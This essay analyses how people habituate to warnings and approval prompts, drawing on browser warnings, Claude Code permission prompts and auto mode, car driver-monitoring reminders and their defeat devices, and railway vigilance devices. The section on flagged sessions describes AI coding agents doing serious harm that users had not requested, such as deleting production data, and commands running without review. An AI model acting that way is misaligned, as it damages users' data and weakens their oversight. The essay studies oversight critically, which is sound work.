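The records do contain signs of habit. The most common certificate error in Chrome was an untrusted issuer, meaning the browser didn't recognise the organisation vouching for the site. People clicked through 82% of these warnings, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, with half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. However, an expired certificate may also surprise people because the site used to work, whereas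 a site with an untrusted issuer has usually shown the same warning on every visit.

### How browser warnings have changed

In 2014, Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, with a bright blue button for leaving and the option to continue hidden behind a link marked "Advanced". Felt, Ainslie and colleagues report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that the share of warnings people heeded rose from 37% to 62%, but surveys showed that people still understood the warning poorly. The design apparently steered them towards leaving without making them much better at recognising an attack, so they probably abandoned more harmless sites too.

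Google Chrome used to mark unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in the address bar. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, point out that people can overlook this label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Since October 2026, Chrome has instead asked all users for permission before connecting to these sites.

Google made this change only after unencrypted sites had become rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome limits the number of warnings by ignoring private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, and by not asking again about sites the user visits regularly. These figures don't measure how well people responded to the warnings.

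### Permissions that expire

Chrome's permission to open an unencrypted site works like an authorization lease that the user renews by revisiting the site. Android app permissions work similarly. If someone doesn't open an app for several months, the system withdraws its access to sensitive features such as the microphone, and the app has to request access again. Because regular use renews the permission without a prompt, users have no renewal prompt to habituate to, but an app that someone opens every day can keep a permission it should never have had.

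macOS Sequoia, released in 2024, periodically prompts people to confirm that an app may still record their screen. The prompts were weekly in early test versions, but Apple made them monthly before release. For someone who uses the same video-call program every day, the right answer is almost always yes, so even a monthly prompt encourages them to approve without thinking.

*A Week to Remember* reports a Google field experiment in which Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six policies for how long the browser remembered their decision to override a certificate warning. Once that permission expired, the same problem triggered the warning again. The researchers waited three months so that even the longest permissions could expire, then collected data on 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. The last column of the table shows how often people who had overridden a warning heeded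 it when it returned.

| Chrome remembered the override for | Warnings heeded | Earlier override reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One browsing session | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Like the fall in the pharmacists' override rate, the rise from 56% to 75% could be due to arithmetic rather than greater caution. If the three-month policy removed 25 of every 100 warnings, all of them repeats that people would have overridden, the same 56 departures would be about 75% of the remaining 75. Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer needless warnings will also make people trust the rest, but these percentages can't show whether that happened.

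The reversals are more informative about renewal. After a week, about four in five people gave the same answer again and the rest changed their minds, so renewal was more than a formality, at least for the minority who left. Weinberger and Felt treat a reversal as a sign that the first decision was a mistake, although they acknowledge that someone might leave because she was distracted. She might also no longer need the site.

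Longer intervals brought more reversals. People may think harder about a question they haven't seen for months, or their circumstances may have changed more. The average reversal rate also depends on who answers. Someone who visits a faulty site every day and always says yes faces far more renewals under a one-day policy than under a three-month policy, which lowers the one-day policy's reversal rate.

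A longer interval keeps a mistaken permission in force longer, so Google compromised on one week. Chrome also ends a permission early if it later finds a valid certificate for the site, because the earlier problem may have come from an attacker on a different network. Unlike a fixed expiry date, a change like this gives the person something new to judge.

When Google asked how long Chrome would remember a decision to proceed past a warning, 49% of Australian respondents and 60% of Americans said they didn't know. People who don't know how long their approval lasts can't weigh the risk properly, however carefully they read the warning.

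### Approvals, plans and standing rules

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users answering prompts had also changed, because Anthropic introduced auto mode in March and people who adopted it stopped answering most prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so a difference in method could account for some of the change.

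Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual actions. Anthropic sees this contrast as evidence that many users click through prompts reflexively. The plan rejections do show that users don't accept everything Claude suggests. But a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach, and most of the commands that follow carry out a plan she has already accepted. Equally careful review of both would produce the same figures if 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changes.

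Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that let certain shell commands run without asking, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. If those are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any command to run without a prompt.

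About 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

Unlike an authorization lease, a standing rule lasts until someone deletes it. If a programmer allows Python in January to stop repeated prompts about running tests, the rule will still apply in June, when the agent writes a Python program that deletes customer records. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

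These choices make the 97% harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that still appear. The people who find prompts most tiresome, and might approve them fastest, may have switched them off. But a narrow rule that allows only harmless commands makes the remaining prompts riskier on average, which should raise the refusal rate. To know how much human review the agent receives, Anthropic would also have to count the actions that ran without a prompt.

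Prompts are becoming rarer even for people who never write a rule, because new sessions now start in auto mode by default. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats using the reviewer interrupt the user at least once. People should habituate more slowly to such infrequent prompts, but neither company's figures show whether people answer them better.

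### Less approval and more interruption

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer of its actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

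One reading is that people grow tired of prompts, nothing terrible happens, and they stop checking. Anthropic favours another reading, in which users change how they supervise. Beginners who approve each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. If that is right, requiring experienced users to approve every action would annoy them without making anyone safer.

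The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users still follow the work, but it is little evidence of whether they would stop a harmful action. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, people had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons.

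Counting interruptions per turn can also make supervision look closer than it is. Suppose a beginner's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. If the beginner interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, that is one interruption per 200 actions for the beginner and one per 222 for the experienced user. The experienced user would then interrupt slightly less often per action and, unlike the beginner, would have refused nothing at a prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many actions a typical turn contained at each level of experience.

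Some of the apparent change may come from differences between people. The study covered users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users begin with manual approval because that was the default. Following the same people over time would remove the differences between people, but not the effects of task difficulty or the default.

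People can't realistically watch the longest tasks continuously. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Vorwerck describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. Nobody could intervene halfway through the night, and Zhou reviewed the finished code the next morning.

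Yet Zhou goes back to approving actions by hand when Claude reviews colleagues' code for him. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every action when the agent is working on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most. But they show that someone can deliberately stop approving routine actions and still approve each one in work where a mistake would be worst.

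Intervening less can also be a sensible response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a task can succeed even if the agent exposes a password while doing it.

### Harm in flagged sessions

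Anthropic has also tried to compare how much damage gets past each kind of review. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

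These are percentages of flagged sessions, which could differ greatly from the percentages of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 5,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions (6.3% of those flagged) and 120 auto mode sessions (2.4%) would have been seriously harmful, almost twice as many in auto mode. If the systems had flagged equal numbers, auto mode would have had far fewer harmful sessions than manual mode. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions in each group nor how often its systems flagged each kind, so the comparison doesn't show which mode is safer overall.

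Users also chose their own mode. Kunsman's habit of switching to manual approval for production systems would put the sessions that could reach a score of 7 in the manual group. Other habits could bias the result the opposite way, since people tend to use auto mode for long tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to do damage. The gap held at every severity level that Anthropic tested, which is some evidence against production work being the whole explanation. But if people use manual approval for risky work in general, that could produce a gap at every level.

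The 6.3% also aren't necessarily failures of human attention. About half of command-line users had standing rules, and those rules still apply in manual mode. If a rule allowed every Python program, a harmful one could have run in a "manually approved" session without a prompt. Anthropic could separate these cases by checking whether a person had approved each harmful action.

The comparison is still useful evidence that manual approval lets some serious harm through in real work, where people's own code and data are at risk. A randomized trial could show how much of the difference comes from the type of review. Anthropic could randomly assign similar sessions to each mode and have graders who don't know the mode examine a random sample, including sessions that weren't flagged.

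### Finding the right answers afterwards

Only the logs of malware and phishing warnings come with a reliable record of which requests people should have refused. The other logs can't show whether a two-second approval was a reflex or a correct decision about a command the user had seen many times.

An audit can supply the missing answers, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose users answer 100,000 prompts, 100 of them bad, and refuse 3,000, including 14 of the bad ones. Experts could examine all 3,000 refusals and find the 14, but they would also need to look for the other 86 among the 97,000 approvals. A random sample of 10,000 approvals would contain about nine of them. With so few, the experts could conclude only that users probably refused between about 8% and 26% of the bad prompts.

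That calculation depends on the experts recognising every bad request, but they may miss some if the danger lies outside the prompt. Examining only the sessions that ended badly would take less work, but it would miss dangerous approvals that happened to do no damage and bad requests that users refused.

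## Drivers observed with hands-on-wheel reminders, and the devices that defeat them

Researchers have put cameras in cars with partial driving automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible for watching the road and taking over when the system fails. The cameras let them see the driver's hands and eyes as well as her response to a reminder, whereas a software log records a click but not where the person was looking.

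Because this leaves the driver with little to do, carmakers add attention reminders, which are alerts to hold the wheel or look at the road. In many cars, a driver who keeps ignoring them loses the use of the system. An attention reminder is therefore a renewal prompt with a fail-closed default, like the vigilance device in a train cab.

### What the sensors measure

The simplest check uses a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. That force serves as evidence that a hand is on the wheel, and the hand as evidence that the driver is paying attention. Either inference can be wrong. A hand resting lightly on the wheel may not turn it enough to register, and a knee can turn it enough to register as a hand.

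A capacitive touch sensor detects the small electrical change when skin touches the steering wheel, so it can register a still hand that a torque sensor would miss. It does not show where the driver is looking. A camera that tracks the eyes and head does, but a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

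Mueller and colleagues studied Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, in 2020 Model 3 cars that relied on a torque sensor to detect the driver's hands. The first reminder was silent. A small icon of grey hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the hands turned red and a tone sounded, followed by a double tone. Finally, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed, and the driver was locked out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The system sometimes skipped stages.

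Carmakers make the first reminder gentle to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. But drivers who know how the reminders escalate know they can usually ignore the first one for several seconds without consequence.

### A month with Autopilot

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the study together. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove one of the cars as their own for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles, and all but 72 of these ended at the first stage.

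| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers kept responding to the reminders, but they had learned how little the system required and how long they could wait before providing it. First-stage reminders per mile rose by 26%, and the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel around those reminders rose by 33 percentage points. But escalated reminders per mile fell by 64%, and drivers with both hands off the wheel put one back as quickly as before. If drivers had simply become numb to the reminders, they would have responded more slowly and let more of them escalate.

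The drivers' behavior after the reminders supports this reading. In 37% of the episodes with usable video, the driver took both hands off the wheel within ten seconds of the reminder ending, and drivers did this about a second sooner in week four than in week one. Most reminders ended when the driver nudged the wheel, and 14% ended when the driver turned a small control dial on it. In 126 cases, the driver nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

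Part of the change may have a less worrying explanation. New drivers may hold the wheel too lightly for the sensor at first, then learn to hold it firmly enough. Reminders with a hand on the wheel would then become rarer, and hands-off reminders would make up a larger share of the total. But that alone would not increase the number of hands-off reminders per mile. If the episodes with usable video were typical, that number rose from about 52 per 1,000 miles in week one to about 189 in week four, while reminders with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. The drivers seem to have learned to hold the wheel firmly enough for the sensor, but also to let go of it more often.

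The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. Most of the drop came from glances at the central screen, where the reminder appeared. Between the first and fourth weeks, glances at the screen around reminders fell by eight percentage points, while glances elsewhere off the road, such as down at a phone, rose by nine. Drivers may have needed to read the reminder less once they knew how to respond to it, though the screen also displayed the map and the car's speed.

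The analysis covered only the reminders and up to ten seconds before and after each one, so it can't show how attentive drivers were for the rest of the trip. It also had no comparison group driving without reminders. Some of the extra distraction might have come from drivers growing comfortable with Autopilot or with an unfamiliar car, rather than from the reminders.

### The same drivers with and without automation

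Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* by also observing people driving without assistance. They followed 29 volunteers for four weeks in a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which required them to keep their hands on the wheel. They recorded how often the drivers had both hands off the wheel or were doing something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating a sandwich.

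In the second fortnight, drivers were more likely to do distracting things with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups of ten people were also more likely to do them while using the system than they had been in the first fortnight. The third group, of nine people, was highly distracted from the beginning and so did not get worse. Its members spent more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist on distracting activities, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

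The third group's cars had updated attention reminders, which evidently did not keep distraction low. But the researchers also recruited this group from people who drove a lot on highways, so the study can't show what effect the update had.

Drivers also choose when to switch automation on, and they may do so on easy stretches, where they would have been more likely to pick up a phone anyway. That could explain some of the gap between assisted and unassisted driving, but it doesn't explain as naturally why two of the groups became more distracted with practice. The Volvo results suggest that the Autopilot drivers' behaviour was not limited to one carmaker or to the few seconds around a reminder.

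### Why drivers buy defeat devices

Some drivers avoid answering reminders by fitting a defeat device, an object that makes a monitoring system register attention or touch when there is none. The simplest is a weight on the steering wheel, which a torque sensor can register as the pull of a hand. The company selling one such product, the Autopilot Buddy, marketed it as a "Tesla autopilot nag reduction device" (NHTSA, *CONSUMER ADVISORY*, 2018). In June 2018, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, sent the company a cease and desist letter telling it to certify that it had ended all American marketing, sales and distribution.

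A weight should not fool a touch sensor, because it does not imitate skin. But reports from China in 2025 described covers that make a touch-sensing wheel register a hand. Drivers there also still use weights. The Chinese motoring columnist 车德钢 (2026), in *脱手五秒就报警*, writes that during the National Day holiday in October 2026, police in several places checked cars for weights at toll stations, fined offenders 200 yuan and gave them three penalty points.

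People may buy these products partly because the reminders annoy them, as the word "nag" suggests. In 52% of the first-stage Autopilot episodes with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared. The reminder would look like a false alarm to that driver, and would be annoying even if it was correct. Not all of these reminders were mistaken, because Mueller and colleagues counted any touch, including a hand resting on the wheel without really holding it.

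At the week-four rate of 331 reminders per 1,000 miles, each lasting about three seconds, a driver would also spend roughly 17 minutes answering them over that distance. People who ignore computer security advice similarly weigh the time it takes against its benefit, but they can usually click past it. A driver who ignores the reminders loses Autopilot, so someone who considers them worthless has a reason to pay for a device that answers them.

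Other drivers want to stop driving altogether. In February 2026, China's top court published a guiding case about a drunk man who had switched on driver assistance, fitted a device to evade its monitoring and gone to sleep in the passenger seat. The case is meant to set a common standard for courts nationwide. 车德钢 reports that the man was guilty of dangerous driving. The ruling established that drivers remain liable even after leaving the driver's seat, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026).

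A sensor that recognised a resting hand would remove the irritated driver's main reason for buying a weight, but it would not deter someone who wanted to sleep. The weight is dangerous in both cases, because a driver who fits one to avoid pointless reminders will also get no reminder if she nods off. A weight that works prevents all reminders, so a low count in the car's records can mean either that the driver is attentive or that the check has stopped working.

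### Gaze tracking and two fatal crashes

Cameras that track where a driver is looking should be harder to fool, because neither a weight nor a touch-sensor cover can fake a driver's gaze. The study cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time. Ford's BlueCruise uses one in its hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped highways. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how that camera failed to flag two drivers who had stopped paying proper attention.

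BlueCruise issued an alert when a driver had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break. Any detected look forward of at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a driver using the system struck a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed its driver. The camera system had recorded where he was looking during the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Duration |
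|---|---|
| Console screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Console screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Console screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The BlueCruise driver looked at the road for one second out of five, and in those five seconds the car travelled about 167 metres. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. He had told police that he was following directions to a charging station, so he may have been glancing between map and road as drivers do in any car. The Autopilot drivers had to learn what their system would accept, whereas BlueCruise required so little attention that a distracted driver could satisfy it without trying.

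The alerts did not hold the driver's attention either. He received one 29 seconds before the crash and another 8 seconds before it. Three seconds after the second alert, he was looking at the console.

In the other crash, in Philadelphia the following month, a driver impaired by alcohol was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when she hit two stationary cars, killing both drivers. The system recorded her looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

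Investigators recreated her position with another driver in the same model of car. Whenever he looked at a phone held in that position, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield. The camera was on the steering column, facing the driver, and could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the windshield. A phone held there thus had much the same effect as a defeat device, even if the driver did not intend it.

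The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on overreliance on automation. The crashes show that gaze tracking can record a driver as attentive when they aren't, even in the seconds before a crash. We can't tell from two crashes how often gaze tracking fails, or how many crashes it prevents by making other drivers look up.

The board recommended that systems warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and that they distinguish looking at the road from looking at objects in front of it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already has similar rules for its top ratings. A system must alert the driver after three seconds of looking away and detect when shorter glances total ten seconds within a 30-second period. The driver has to look at the road for two full seconds to reset that count, ten times as long as BlueCruise required.

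It is unclear whether this rule would have produced another warning in San Antonio. The driver's two alerts each followed at least five seconds of looking away, for a total of at least ten seconds. But a two-second look at the road between the alerts would have reset the count, and the camera system did not record where he was looking during that time.

### Lockouts in China's new standard

China's mandatory national standard GB 47955-2026 combines gaze tracking with lockouts. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026), but carmakers may have longer to comply. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports that the April 2026 draft gave newly approved models 13 more months and existing models 25, which would put the deadlines in February 2028 and February 2029.

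车德钢 describes the final terms. Cars must monitor the driver's hands and eyes whenever the system is on, and drivers can't switch the monitoring off. A driver who lets go of the wheel gets a prompt after five seconds and a stronger warning if she does not respond. A driver who looks away gets an alert after five seconds, a stronger one three seconds later, and an order to take control five seconds after that. If she does not take over within another ten seconds, the car stops itself safely.

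That emergency stop, or three of the stronger warnings within any 30 minutes, triggers a lockout. The driver loses the assistance for at least 30 minutes and can't restore it manually during the same power-on cycle. Ge (2025), in *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, reported that the September 2025 draft also set a minimum of 30 minutes.

Counting warnings over half an hour improves on treating each one separately because it penalises a driver who repeatedly lets them escalate, but it leaves out first-stage prompts. At 60 mph, the Autopilot drivers in week four would have triggered about ten of these prompts in 30 minutes, and if they had answered each one in time, none would have counted towards a lockout. On the Chinese timings, a driver could repeatedly look away for just under eight seconds and look back without receiving a stronger warning.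 At 120 km/h, the car would travel about 265 metres each time the driver looked away.

Lockouts became rarer in the Autopilot study, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that they deter excessive misuse. The evidence is thin because one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts and nobody drove a car without the lockout feature. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder began. Some of these drivers may have been distracted, but drivers who are locked out for holding the wheel too lightly learn as much about satisfying the sensor as about watching the road.

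The lockout was also hard to understand. Three of the four drivers who experienced one tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. If they did not realise that they were being punished, or why, the lockout is unlikely to have taught them to pay attention.

China's standard also requires drivers to confirm periodically that they have read and understood the system's instructions, according to 太原新闻网's *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (2026). This is a much weaker check, because drivers can confirm without reading the instructions, as people do with terms and conditions.

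### Looking at the road and seeing what is there

Gaze tracking has an advantage over a torque check even when drivers do the minimum. A driver can nudge the wheel all day without learning anything about the traffic, but a camera that works properly requires her to look at the road, where she may notice a stopped car. A check that is harder to fake can therefore restore some attention, provided it requires a long enough look. A minimum of 0.2 seconds was clearly too short in San Antonio. Two seconds gives a driver a better chance of noticing a hazard, although she may still be thinking about something else.

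A lockout gives people who value the system a reason to answer reminders promptly, but if a nudge of the wheel counts as an answer, they can avoid the lockout without paying more attention. With a good camera, the system can require them to look at the road instead.

Neither the Autopilot nor the Volvo study measured whether drivers noticed hazards. A better test would randomly assign drivers to torque reminders, gaze reminders, or gaze reminders with lockouts. After several weeks of practice, it would measure how quickly each group reacted to a stopped vehicle on a closed track. If drivers with gaze reminders looked at the road more but reacted no sooner, they would have learned only to look attentive.

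Stricter monitoring is also likely to interrupt more people who are driving safely, which would give them a reason to bypass it. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows the programme to withhold a car's driver monitoring score if road tests reveal serious problems with driver acceptance. That encourages carmakers to reduce false reminders, but they could also improve acceptance by making reminders easier to satisfy.

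## Rail accident inquiries and the vigilance button

Car drivers learn within weeks how little they have to do to satisfy an attention reminder, while train drivers may respond to a vigilance device for their whole career. When a train driver passes a red signal, investigators can compare the times of the driver's responses with the train's position and speed.

### A timer and a horn

The 60-second vigilance device on New South Wales coal trains worked from a timer. The crew had 17 seconds to respond to its light and another 17 to respond to its bell before the brakes came on. Pressing the button showed little more than that someone in the cab was conscious.

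Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) is linked to the signals. McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, explain that a magnet on the track triggers a bell sound in the cab if the next signal is green and a horn if it is yellow or red. The train brakes automatically unless the driver presses a button to cancel the horn. Cancelling it brings up a visual reminder on the desk, which drivers call the "sunflower". The press is therefore evidence that the driver received a particular warning, but not that she read the signal correctly, because the horn is the same for yellow and red.

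Once a driver has cancelled the horn, the train will stop at a red signal only if the driver brakes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Alteration of train automated warning systems* describes a similar system in which a driver must usually acknowledge at least two alerts before reaching a red signal. If the driver fails to hear an alert, the train makes an emergency stop. This fail-closed default does not protect against a driver who acknowledges the alerts and carries on.

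### Two presses before a red signal

At 6:32 on the morning of 23 October 1997, a loaded coal train ran into the back of another standing at a signal near Beresfield, New South Wales. The collision prompted the case study by Haworth and colleagues. The official inquiry, the New South Wales Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision, Beresfield NSW, 23 October 1997*, reconstructed the last two minutes from the locomotive's data recorder.

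The train passed a yellow signal at 6:30:15 and then gradually gained speed. Someone acknowledged the vigilance device at 6:30:54 and again at 6:31:20. At 6:31:46 the train passed a red signal at 63 km/h. The driver applied the emergency brake 16 seconds later, but the train was still travelling at 50 km/h when it hit the other train. The driver and his assistant, whose duties included watching for signals, had jumped out and suffered serious injuries.

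The two acknowledgements were 26 seconds apart, but the light did not flash until 60 seconds after a reset, so the second press came 34 seconds before any prompt was due. Someone who presses early out of habit never has to notice the light. Alternatively, each man may have pressed once, since both had a button and the recorder did not log which one was used.

Both men remembered little, and tests found no fault with the signals. The investigators thought the driver was probably not asleep, partly because he had waved back to the driver of a passing train near the start of this stretch. They thought he more likely had "Automatic Behaviour Syndrome", a state of fatigue in which people can perform simple, familiar tasks but can't respond quickly to critical ones. A computer model of the men's shifts gave them fatigue scores of 83 to 84, just above the recommended maximum of 80 for work such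 as train driving.

However, the model estimated fatigue from the crew's working hours, and nobody had measured how much they slept. The crew had also reported seeing only green signals on the return journey, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when rested. Fatigue probably contributed, but the recorder can't show how much.

Haworth and colleagues found that responses to the device were largely automatic, and they also found problems with the position, colour and use of its lights and sounds. They write that the crew kept acknowledging the device until a collision was inevitable. But the last press the inquiry lists came earlier, 26 seconds before the red signal, when the train still had room to stop.

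### Falling asleep between prompts

New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) investigated a collision involving a driver who had fallen asleep. Its report, *express freight Train 828 and express freight Train 951 collision Middleton*, describes a head-on collision at about 4 a.m. on 8 December 2000, after a freight train passed a red signal. Its driver was working his eleventh consecutive shift and sixth night in a row. He remembered seeing a yellow signal, then waking beneath a road bridge 510 metres before the red one.

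The driver's vigilance device lit a lamp after 50 seconds without a reset, sounded a buzzer 10 seconds later and applied the brakes 10 seconds after that. It had operated four times in the last six minutes, and he had responded within 5 to 12 seconds each time, which TAIC considered normal. His last response came 56 seconds before impact, when he moved the throttle to idle, because moving a control reset the timer just as pressing the button did.

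TAIC inferred that he was close to sleep at that moment but cut the power deliberately, because the yellow signal meant he should expect a stop or a very low speed limit. But he thought he had slept for about 400 metres before the bridge, or roughly 25 seconds at the train's speed. He moved the throttle only 13 seconds before the bridge, so if his estimate was right, he reset the device in his sleep. The recorder logged the throttle movement, but this doesn't show which account is correct.

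In both collisions, the device could not have stopped the train in time, even if the driver had lost consciousness immediately after the last reset. The times below are calculated from the recorder data and each device's settings.

| | Beresfield | Middleton |
|---|---|---|
| Last reset | 65 s before impact | 56 s before impact |
| Next light due | 5 s before impact | 6 s before impact |
| Automatic braking due | 29 s after impact | 14 s after impact |

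A more demanding prompt might have roused the Beresfield driver at 6:31:20. But a driver can be fully alert when she answers a prompt, however demanding, and still fall asleep a few seconds later.

TAIC had already identified this problem in *Report 00-115*, on a derailment at Westmere in September 2000. It recommended that the operator, Tranz Rail, revise the device to protect better against "short duration microsleeps" (brief, involuntary episodes of sleep). TAIC records that Tranz Rail accepted the recommendation. *Report 02-107* found the same weakness after a collision in January 2002, and *Report 02-116* found it again after a derailment that killed a driver, although that crew had also drunk alcohol before starting work.

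A much longer lapse occurred in May 2007. According to TAIC's *express freight Train 720, track warrant overrun at Seddon*, a driver passed the station where he should have stopped for a new authorization. He remembered nothing of the next 28 minutes and 15 kilometres, until train control called him on the radio. The device would have stopped the train after about 70 seconds without a reset, so he must have reset it more than 20 times.

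The driver did more than press the button. The line crosses a pass with sharp curves, and the recorder logged several uses of the brakes. A sleep specialist later diagnosed him with mild sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing and leaves people sleepy during the day. But his memory loss doesn't prove that he was asleep for 28 minutes, since people who are awake can also drive a familiar route and remember little of it. Asleep or awake, he operated the train and kept resetting its vigilance device without noticing that he had no permission to be there.

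### Cancelling the horn before it sounds

An AWS warning should be harder to acknowledge without thinking, because the horn sounds at a relevant moment. McLeod and colleagues quote the railway author Stanley Hall, who wrote after a crash at Watford Junction in 1996 that it seemed inconceivable for a driver to acknowledge two warnings and not brake for the red signal, "yet it happens". In 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, in London, and collided with a high-speed train, killing 31 people. The signal was hard to see in bright, low sunlight, and Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, thought the driver had probably believed it allowed him to proceed.

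A driver who misinterprets what a warning refers to may cancel the horn deliberately. McLeod and colleagues call this a mode error. In British records from 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of passing a red signal was a failure to respond to an earlier cautionary signal. In these cases, the drivers cancelled the warning correctly but then did not brake as they should have.

The horn had become easier to misinterpret because the railway also used it for speed restrictions and some level crossings. A driver might cancel one horn for a yellow signal and the next for a speed limit that the train was already obeying. The sunflower looked the same in both cases, so she had to remember that it still applied to the signal.

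Some drivers also cancel warnings by reflex. Of 277 drivers McLeod and colleagues surveyed, 155 (56%) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Most of them had done so only a few times, but about 2% did it daily. The true figures could be higher, because people may not notice what they do automatically.

The researchers also examined a small sample of train recordings containing 11 horn warnings. In seven cases the driver was already pressing the cancel button when the horn began. In the other four, he took an average of 0.60 seconds to respond. He had apparently seen the magnet on the track and anticipated the horn. That requires some attention to the line, and he may have read the signal as well. But the horn was supposed to direct his attention to the signal, and it could not do that if he was already pressing the button when it sounded.

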